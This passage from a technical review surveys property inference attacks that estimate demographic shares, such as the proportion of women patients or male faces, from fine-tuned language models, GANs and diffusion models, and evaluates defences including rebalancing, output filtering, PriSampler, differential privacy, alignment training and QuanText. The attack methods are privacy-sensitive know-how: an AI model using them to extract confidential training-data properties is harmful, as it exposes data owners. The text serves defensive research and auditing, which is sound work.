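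Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three public language models on conversations between patients and doctors, and tried to infer what share of the patients were women. They used two kinds of fine-tuning. In question-answering mode, the model learns to produce the doctor's answer to a given question. In chat-completion mode, it learns the whole conversation, including the patient's part, where the patient's gender usually appears.

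One generation-based attack on language models resembles counting random outputs. Researchers wrote three prompts, such as an opening line from a patient with a medical question, and collected 2,000 texts for each. Another language model labelled the patient's gender in each text, and the researchers averaged the labels after discarding unclear cases.

The shadow-model attack fine-tunes five or six models at each of seven shares of women in the training data, from 20% to 80%. It then measures how often certain words appear in each model's output and trains a meta-model to predict the share from those frequencies. The best words for this included "his", "her" and "female" for chat-completion models, and "ovaries" and "spotting" for question-answering models.

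The table averages the published absolute errors, in percentage points, over targets with 30%, 50% and 70% women.

| Base model | Question-answering: generation | Question-answering: shadow | Chat-completion: generation | Chat-completion: shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia | 26.8 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3 | 14.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Always answering 50% | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

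In chat-completion mode, generation has the lowest error for all three models and needs few outputs. For Llama-3, 500 texts were enough to bring the error below 2 points. In question-answering mode, generation does worse than always guessing 50%. The shadow-model attack does clearly better than that guess for the two Llama models but only matches it for Pythia.

The generation attack fails in question-answering mode because the model never learns to write the patients' questions, so the questions it generates reflect its base model instead. Before fine-tuning, 64% of the patients in Llama-1's texts were women. After fine-tuning on sets with 30% and 50% women, the attack's errors were 36.5 and 15.5 percentage points. If these were overestimates, both estimates were about 66%, close to the base model's share. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* describes how a model's owner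 can use alignment training to shift the proportions in its output, which can also make counting misleading.

Huang and colleagues also used the generation attack to estimate how many conversations concerned three medical topics. The errors were 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points for mental disorders (5.1% of the data), 1.4 to 3.9 for digestive disorders (12.7%), and 4.6 to 8.0 for childbirth (10.6%). The childbirth errors were 43% to 75% of the true share. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the base models avoid the subject.

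Low errors on small shares can be misleading. For mental disorders, Pythia's error was about 1.8 points in question-answering mode, the same as before any fine-tuning, so the attack had gained nothing from the private data. Asking Llama-1 directly for the percentage of digestive disorders gave an error of 0.2 points, lower than the generation attack's. But the same approach was off by 9.2 points for childbirth, so the low error on digestive disorders was probably luck.

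The shadow-model attack resembles optimised codes only in using shadow models with known shares. It tunes how the investigator interprets the outputs and leaves the prompts as Huang and colleagues wrote them. It also uses about 100,000 outputs per prompt, compared with 2,000 for the generation attack, but Zhou and colleagues tuned codes to use fewer outputs.

A better parallel is the method of sending random codes to a GAN and correcting the count with a line fitted on shadow models. Both methods use inputs without optimising them, and both use shadow models to learn how to estimate the share from the outputs. But for Llama-1 in question-answering mode, a line fitted to the gender count would not have worked, because the count hardly changed with the true share. The words in the generated texts contained evidence that was absent from the gender labels. An investigator who already has shadow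 GANs could try the same approach by measuring several features of the random outputs and learning which of them vary with the share.

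## What a leaked share enables, and how to reduce the leak

How accurate an estimate must be depends on its use. A critic who suspects that a face collection has 30% men rather than 50% can take 100 random outputs and check whether fewer than 40% show men. With a faithful generator and a perfect classifier, this check is wrong only about 2% of the time. A rival who wants to know whether 8% or 9% of a bank's customers default would need about 12,000 outputs for the same confidence, and the generator's error would have to stay well below half a percentage point.

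### Using the share to improve a membership test

Zhou and colleagues show that a leaked share can also help decide whether a particular photograph was in the training set. The basic test, which Chen and colleagues designed, measures the photograph's distance from the closest generated image and subtracts the corresponding distance for a reference generator. It classifies the photograph as a member if the result is below a threshold.

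Zhou and colleagues shift this threshold by λ(2P − 1), where P is the share of the training set with the same gender as the person in the photograph, and λ is 2. If the training set has 30% men, the threshold falls by 0.8 for a man and rises by 0.8 for a woman, so the test accepts women more easily.

GANs were trained on 2,048 celebrity photographs and tested on those photographs and 6,144 others. When 30% of the training photographs showed men, knowing that share raised the score from 0.52 to 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain was larger when the training set was more skewed.

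Gender alone could explain this gain. The score is the probability that a random member ranks above a random non-member, with ties counting half. Let a be the share of men among the members and b their share among the non-members. Someone who never queries the generator and simply ranks all women above all men scores

(1 − a)b + ½[(1 − a)(1 − b) + ab] = 0.5 + (b − a)/2

With 30% men among the members and 50% among the non-members, this comes to 0.60. If both groups had 30% men, it would be 0.50, and shifting the threshold would only add noise.

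Zhou and colleagues don't report the gender mix of the non-members, but 50% men would fit their result. Suppose that gender decides the ranking and that the distance only ranks people of the same gender, with its original score of 0.52. Half of all pairs then have the same gender, and the combined score is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.61

With 40% men among the non-members, roughly the proportion in CelebA, the same calculation gives only 0.56.

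A quarter of the 8,192 photographs were in the training set. If half of the others were of men, knowing the share raises the probability of membership from 25% to 32% for a woman and lowers it to 17% for a man. Because the probability is the same for every woman, the share doesn't help the investigator tell which women were in the training set.

The estimate doesn't need to be precise for this purpose. When Zhou and colleagues supplied the test with shares below the true 30%, the score hardly changed, but the gain vanished as the supplied share approached 50%. This would be expected if the gain depends mainly on which gender is in the majority. If the supplied share were above 50%, the test would favour men, and the calculation above would give a score of 0.41, worse than guessing.

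An error of 10 points therefore does no harm when the true share is 30%. When the true share is 45%, an estimate from 100 random outputs would give the wrong majority about 16% of the time, but even a correct answer would raise the score only to about 0.54.

### Combining attacks on classifiers

Liu and colleagues tested whether an inferred share also helps other attacks on image classifiers. For membership inference, they trained a small network to choose how large an adjustment to make for each image. On one classifier of everyday objects, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 66.9%. At a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members, the attack identified 0.2% of members, up from none. Many of the other gains were small.

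The source of even these gains is unclear. The adjustment is proportional to P − 0.5, but Liu and colleagues say they used classifiers trained on evenly split data for this test. P − 0.5 is then zero, so the share should have made no difference.

Liu and colleagues report much larger gains for attribute inference, here meaning guessing an attribute of one image from a classifier's internal values. On the classifier of everyday objects, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 89.4% after they used the inferred share to decide how to sample the auxiliary data. The original attack had failed on this classifier, giving every image the same label. Where the original attack already worked, accuracy rose by between about 1 and 8 points. Since the target's data were evenly split, the inferred share led to an evenly split auxiliary set. An investigator could have balanced that set without inferring anything,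 and they don't compare against this option.

### Rebalancing the training data

An owner can hide the original share by changing it before training. Zhou and colleagues added handwritten digits to a training set to give it a false distribution. The cosine similarity between the inferred and original distributions fell from 0.99 to 0.88. If every digit's true share were 10%, this drop would mean the error grew from about 1.4 to 5.4 percentage points per digit.

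The generator still reveals the make-up of the enlarged training set, but the secret is the original share. If the owner always balances to 50%, and the added men resemble those already present, the final distribution is the same whatever the original share was. Adding a fixed number of men gives weaker protection, because an investigator who knows that the owner added 8,000 men to a set of 40,000 can infer the new share and subtract those men to find the original one.

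If the smaller of two groups makes up a share a of N items, balancing the set takes (1 − 2a)N extra items from that group. For 40,000 faces with 30% men, the owner must find 16,000 more men or delete 16,000 women. Copying the existing men is easier, but the generator may then memorise them, which would help a membership test. Zhou and colleagues also warn that rebalancing can make the generator worse. The main advantage of rebalancing is that it also protects a generator that anyone can download, since there is no separate filter to remove.

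### Filtering the outputs

An owner who runs the generator as a service can instead hold back some outputs. Suppose a share p of the outputs show men, and p is below 50%. The owner keeps all the men and an equal number of women, which is 2p of the total, and discards

1 − 2p

At p = 10%, the service discards 80% of all outputs, so it must generate five images for each one it releases. At p = 30%, it discards 40%.

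Hu and Pang extend the calculation to several independent attributes. If two attributes each have a share of 10%, making all four combinations equally common means discarding 96% of the outputs. An owner who only wants each attribute to appear in half of the released images needs to discard 80%. However, 90% of the released images would then have exactly one of the two attributes, which might look suspicious. The waste matters most for diffusion models, which take many steps to generate each image.

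Filtering can also leak the share through its rejection rate, which an investigator with latent-input access can measure by submitting random codes. If the filter refuses 40% of them, an investigator who knows its rule can work out that p is 30%. The service could return another image instead of refusing, but longer response times might still reveal the rate.

Mistakes by the owner's classifier also cause leakage. Suppose it labels 95% of men and 95% of women correctly, and the owner releases equal numbers of images with each label. If 10% of the unfiltered images show men, 34% of the released images actually show men. If 30% of the unfiltered images do, 46% of the released images do. An investigator with a better classifier could tell these cases apart.

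### Steering the outputs with PriSampler

PriSampler, Hu and Pang's defence for diffusion models, avoids discarding images by steering each one towards a chosen attribute. It needs no retraining and works as follows:

1. Generate many images, saving a partly denoised version of each, and score the finished images with a property classifier.
2. Fit a flat boundary (a linear support vector machine) that separates the partly denoised men from the partly denoised women. Let h be the direction at right angles to this boundary.
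3. For each new image, pause at the same denoising step, replace the partly denoised image x with x + αh, and continue. A positive α steers towards a man and a negative α towards a woman, so the owner uses each sign half the time.

On celebrity faces, this brought the estimated share of men to within 1.8 points of 50% in every test, even when the training set had only 10% men. Protecting gender and age together was harder, with estimates up to 7.4 points away from the intended 50%. Hu and Pang suggest that the two attributes are entangled in images, so changing one also changes the other.

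Image quality fell. For a model trained on images that were 30% male, the FID (lower is better) rose from 25.6 to 40.0 with one sampler and from 23.3 to 44.4 with another. Some of this increase is unavoidable because the FID compares the balanced outputs with training images that are still 30% male. Hu and Pang also attribute the increase to less varied images.

Hu and Pang measured the face results with the same property classifiers they used to build the defence. Those classifiers put the share at 50%, but a different classifier might not.

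On tables, PriSampler split the generated rows exactly 50/50 for every two-valued property. To measure how this affected the data's usefulness, Hu and Pang trained a classifier on the generated rows and tested it on real ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 0.4 points when they balanced gender in census data, but by 6.4 points when they balanced age in banking data.

However, PriSampler changes the protected column of a table without affecting the others. *QuanText* warns that an investigator can recover a share from attributes correlated with it. Suppose 40% of the men and 10% of the women in a dataset work in construction. If 30% of the records belong to men, 19% of all records are construction workers'. Changing the gender column to 50% men leaves that 19% intact, and anyone who knows the two rates can solve

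0.4p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.19

to get p = 30%. Filtering whole records does not have this weakness. It would bring construction workers to 25% whatever the original share of men, as long as the rates within each gender stayed the same.

Hu and Pang argue that PriSampler would also stop an investigator who knows how it works, but they did not test this.

### Why differential privacy does not hide a share

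Differential privacy is a standard protection for individual records. A training procedure satisfies it if replacing any one record changes the probability of every possible result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

In a set of 40,000 faces, replacing one record changes the share of men by at most 0.0025 percentage points. The owner could publish the share with random noise of about that size and still satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1. Turning a set with 30% men into one with 50% takes 8,000 replacements, so the guarantee allows the probability of any output to differ between the two sets by a factor of up to e^(8,000ε). At ε = 1, this factor is so large that the guarantee gives practically no protection against someone telling the two sets apart.

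Differentially private training usually limits each record's influence on the model and adds noise to every update. *QuanText* explains that this noise averages to zero, so it largely cancels out in totals and proportions. Strong noise can still obscure a share by ruining the generator, as Hu and Pang found when they compared PriSampler with differentially private diffusion models. All the training sets in the table had 30% men.

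| Training faces | Defence | FID | Estimated share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 25.6 | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 446.4 | 100.0% |
| 1,000 | PriSampler | 40.0 | 50.4% |
| 50,000 | None | 24.7 | 28.2% |
| 50,000 | Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 121.6 | 44.0% |
| 50,000 | Differential privacy, ε = 50 | 103.6 | 24.2% |
| 50,000 | PriSampler | 45.5 | 50.4% |

With 1,000 training faces, the differentially private model produced almost no recognisable images, so its estimate of 100% is meaningless. With 50,000, it produced vague or distorted faces. At ε = 50, the estimate was still within 6 percentage points of the true share.

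Liu and colleagues found the same limitation in classifiers. On images of everyday objects, their property inference was right 89% of the time both without differential privacy and with ε = 10, although the classifier trained with ε = 10 labelled only 29% of its test images correctly.

### Defences for text

*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* adapts alignment training, which developers normally use to make language models helpful and safe. The owner of a fine-tuned model samples texts from it, labels the patient's gender in each, and trains the model to produce more texts about patients of the under-represented gender. The paper tests DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected texts, and GRPO, which rewards texts that move the current share towards the target and stops once the share is close enough.

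The table shows average errors, in percentage points, for models trained on whole conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. The owner's target was 50%. The last column shows how closely the model's medical answers match those of doctors.

| Defence | Error when counting outputs | Error with shadow models | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
| Balanced training data | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 |
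| Changed sampling temperature | 9.2 | 28.9 | 0.802 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |
| Always answering 50% | 13.3 | 13.3 | – |

Alignment training with DPO stopped the simple counting attack without lowering answer quality, and it took less than half an hour on two GPUs. The shadow-model attack, which uses word frequencies, still did much better than always answering 50%. Balancing the training data stopped both attacks, but it requires the original data and a new training run.

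An investigator could exploit DPO's error of 17.4 points, even though it appears to offer the best protection against counting. The estimates were on average 4.3 points from 50%, and the true shares were 13.3 points from 50%. These distances add up to 17.6, almost exactly the error, which suggests that DPO tended to push the share past 50%. Training sets with 30% women would then produce slightly more than 50% women, and those with 70% slightly less than 50%. An investigator who knew this could infer the direction of the original skew by reversing the skew in the outputs. GRPO's figures do not show this pattern.

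The protection was also weaker on prompts that the owner had not used in the alignment training. On four such prompts, the error from counting was 11.7 points with DPO and 7.6 with GRPO, compared with 4.2 without a defence. The word "her" also remained strongly correlated with the true share of women. An investigator who expected the defence could apply the same alignment training to the shadow models and learn which words still reveal the share.

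*QuanText* protects a collection of texts before its owner releases it. It changes the protected share together with the attributes correlated with it, and chooses the new values partly at random:

1. Use public data to learn how the attributes depend on one another, and construct γ candidate distributions for each part of that structure.
2. Find the k candidates closest to the private data, and pick one of them at random.
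3. Have a language model rewrite the private texts so that their attributes follow the chosen distribution.

Because the choice is random, a guarantee is possible even against an investigator who knows the method. With a single attribute, releasing the texts multiplies the best possible chance of guessing the share by at most γ/k. If γ/k is 4, a 1% chance becomes at most 4%. The guarantee also covers any generator later trained on the released texts. It assumes that the language model rewrites every text exactly as instructed and that the style of a text reveals nothing about its content. If style depends on content, the bound weakens.

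In an experiment with 3,000 political tweets, lowering γ/k from 12 to 2 raised the investigator's error from about 1 point to 10 and reduced a combined measure of the data's usefulness from 0.85 to 0.77. For γ/k of 8 or less, *QuanText* caused larger investigator errors and kept the data more useful than two differentially private methods did. The experiments only tested an investigator who labels the released texts and counts the labels, so they don't show how well the method resists inference from correlated attributes, which is its main purpose.

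### Withholding control of the latent codes

None of these defences specifically targets optimised latent codes. A provider can block such codes by drawing every latent code itself, so that the investigator sees only outputs and must estimate the share by counting random ones. The investigator loses any saving in queries from optimisation, but the share still leaks. This would add little protection in the published GAN experiments, where optimised codes had at best a small advantage over random ones.

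Services that accept a seed number should mix it with a secret value. Otherwise, an investigator who knows the random-number generator could calculate the code that each seed produces, try thousands of these codes on shadow generators and submit the seeds that produce the most informative ones.

Services that need to let users choose codes, for example to edit faces, could apply a fixed secret rotation to every code before it reaches the generator. Rotation leaves the Gaussian prior unchanged, so image quality and the overall share would stay the same, and the same code would still give the same face. But the rotation would also change the directions of a set of codes tuned on shadow generators, so that set should work no better than a random one.

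This rotation would be most useful where codes are more likely to transfer, which is when the owner and the investigator started from the same public model or both used diffusion models. Separately trained GANs may already differ by an arbitrary rotation. The rotation would not stop antithetic pairs, because z and −z are still opposites after it is applied. It also cannot protect a published generator, since anyone who has the model can bypass the rotation.

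### How to test a defence

A defence can produce a large average error while leaving the share easy to recover. Suppose it moves every output share halfway to 50%, so that training sets with 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% men produce outputs with 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60% men. Someone who just counts the men in the outputs will be wrong by 6 points on average. An investigator who knows the defence can double each estimate's distance from 50% and recover the true share. This also doubles the sampling error, but only to 2 points with 2,500 outputs.

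A test should therefore include these steps:

1. Train several generators at each of several known shares, and apply the defence to all of them.
2. Estimate the shares by counting random outputs. If users can choose codes, also try optimised codes with the same number of outputs.
3. Repeat both methods with an investigator who knows the defence. This investigator applies it to the shadow generators, tunes the codes on those defended shadows, and uses them to learn how the count relates to the true share.
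4. Label the outputs with a classifier that played no part in the defence, and check whether correlated attributes still reveal the share.
5. Measure output quality at several strengths of the defence. For images, compare the outputs with real photographs that have the share the defence aims for.

The defence works if the estimates in steps 2 to 4 no longer depend on the true share.

*Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* is a good example of step 5. Its two defences add or remove the connections in a graph that matter least to a separate classifier, one before training and the other in the finished outputs. The paper plots protection against usefulness at several strengths of defence and compares the results with differential privacy and random changes. At the same level of usefulness, the targeted changes protected better than either alternative.

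If the owner alters a number of connections equal to 10% of those in each generated graph, the total can change by at most 10%. An investigator who knows about this defence can still calculate the original average number of connections to within about 11%, even without knowing which ones changed. The defence may disrupt a membership test, but it cannot hide a large difference in density.

### The conflict with audits

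Zhou and colleagues propose using property inference to check whether a model's training data are biased, but any successful defence against it would also prevent this check. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* acknowledges that owners could use its method to conceal demographic bias, but judges that the benefits of confidentiality outweigh this risk.

Hu and Pang present balanced outputs as a gain in fairness, and users benefit if a service stops producing nine images of women for every one of a man. But a model trained on few men may still produce less varied or less realistic images of men, which a balanced count would not reveal. An auditor who has only the outputs should therefore compare the quality and variety of the images of men with those of women.

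An auditor who wants to check the training data itself needs access that the public lacks. The owner could let the auditor count the records under a confidentiality agreement. Access to the undefended generator is a weaker alternative, and it works only if the defence changed the outputs and not the training set.
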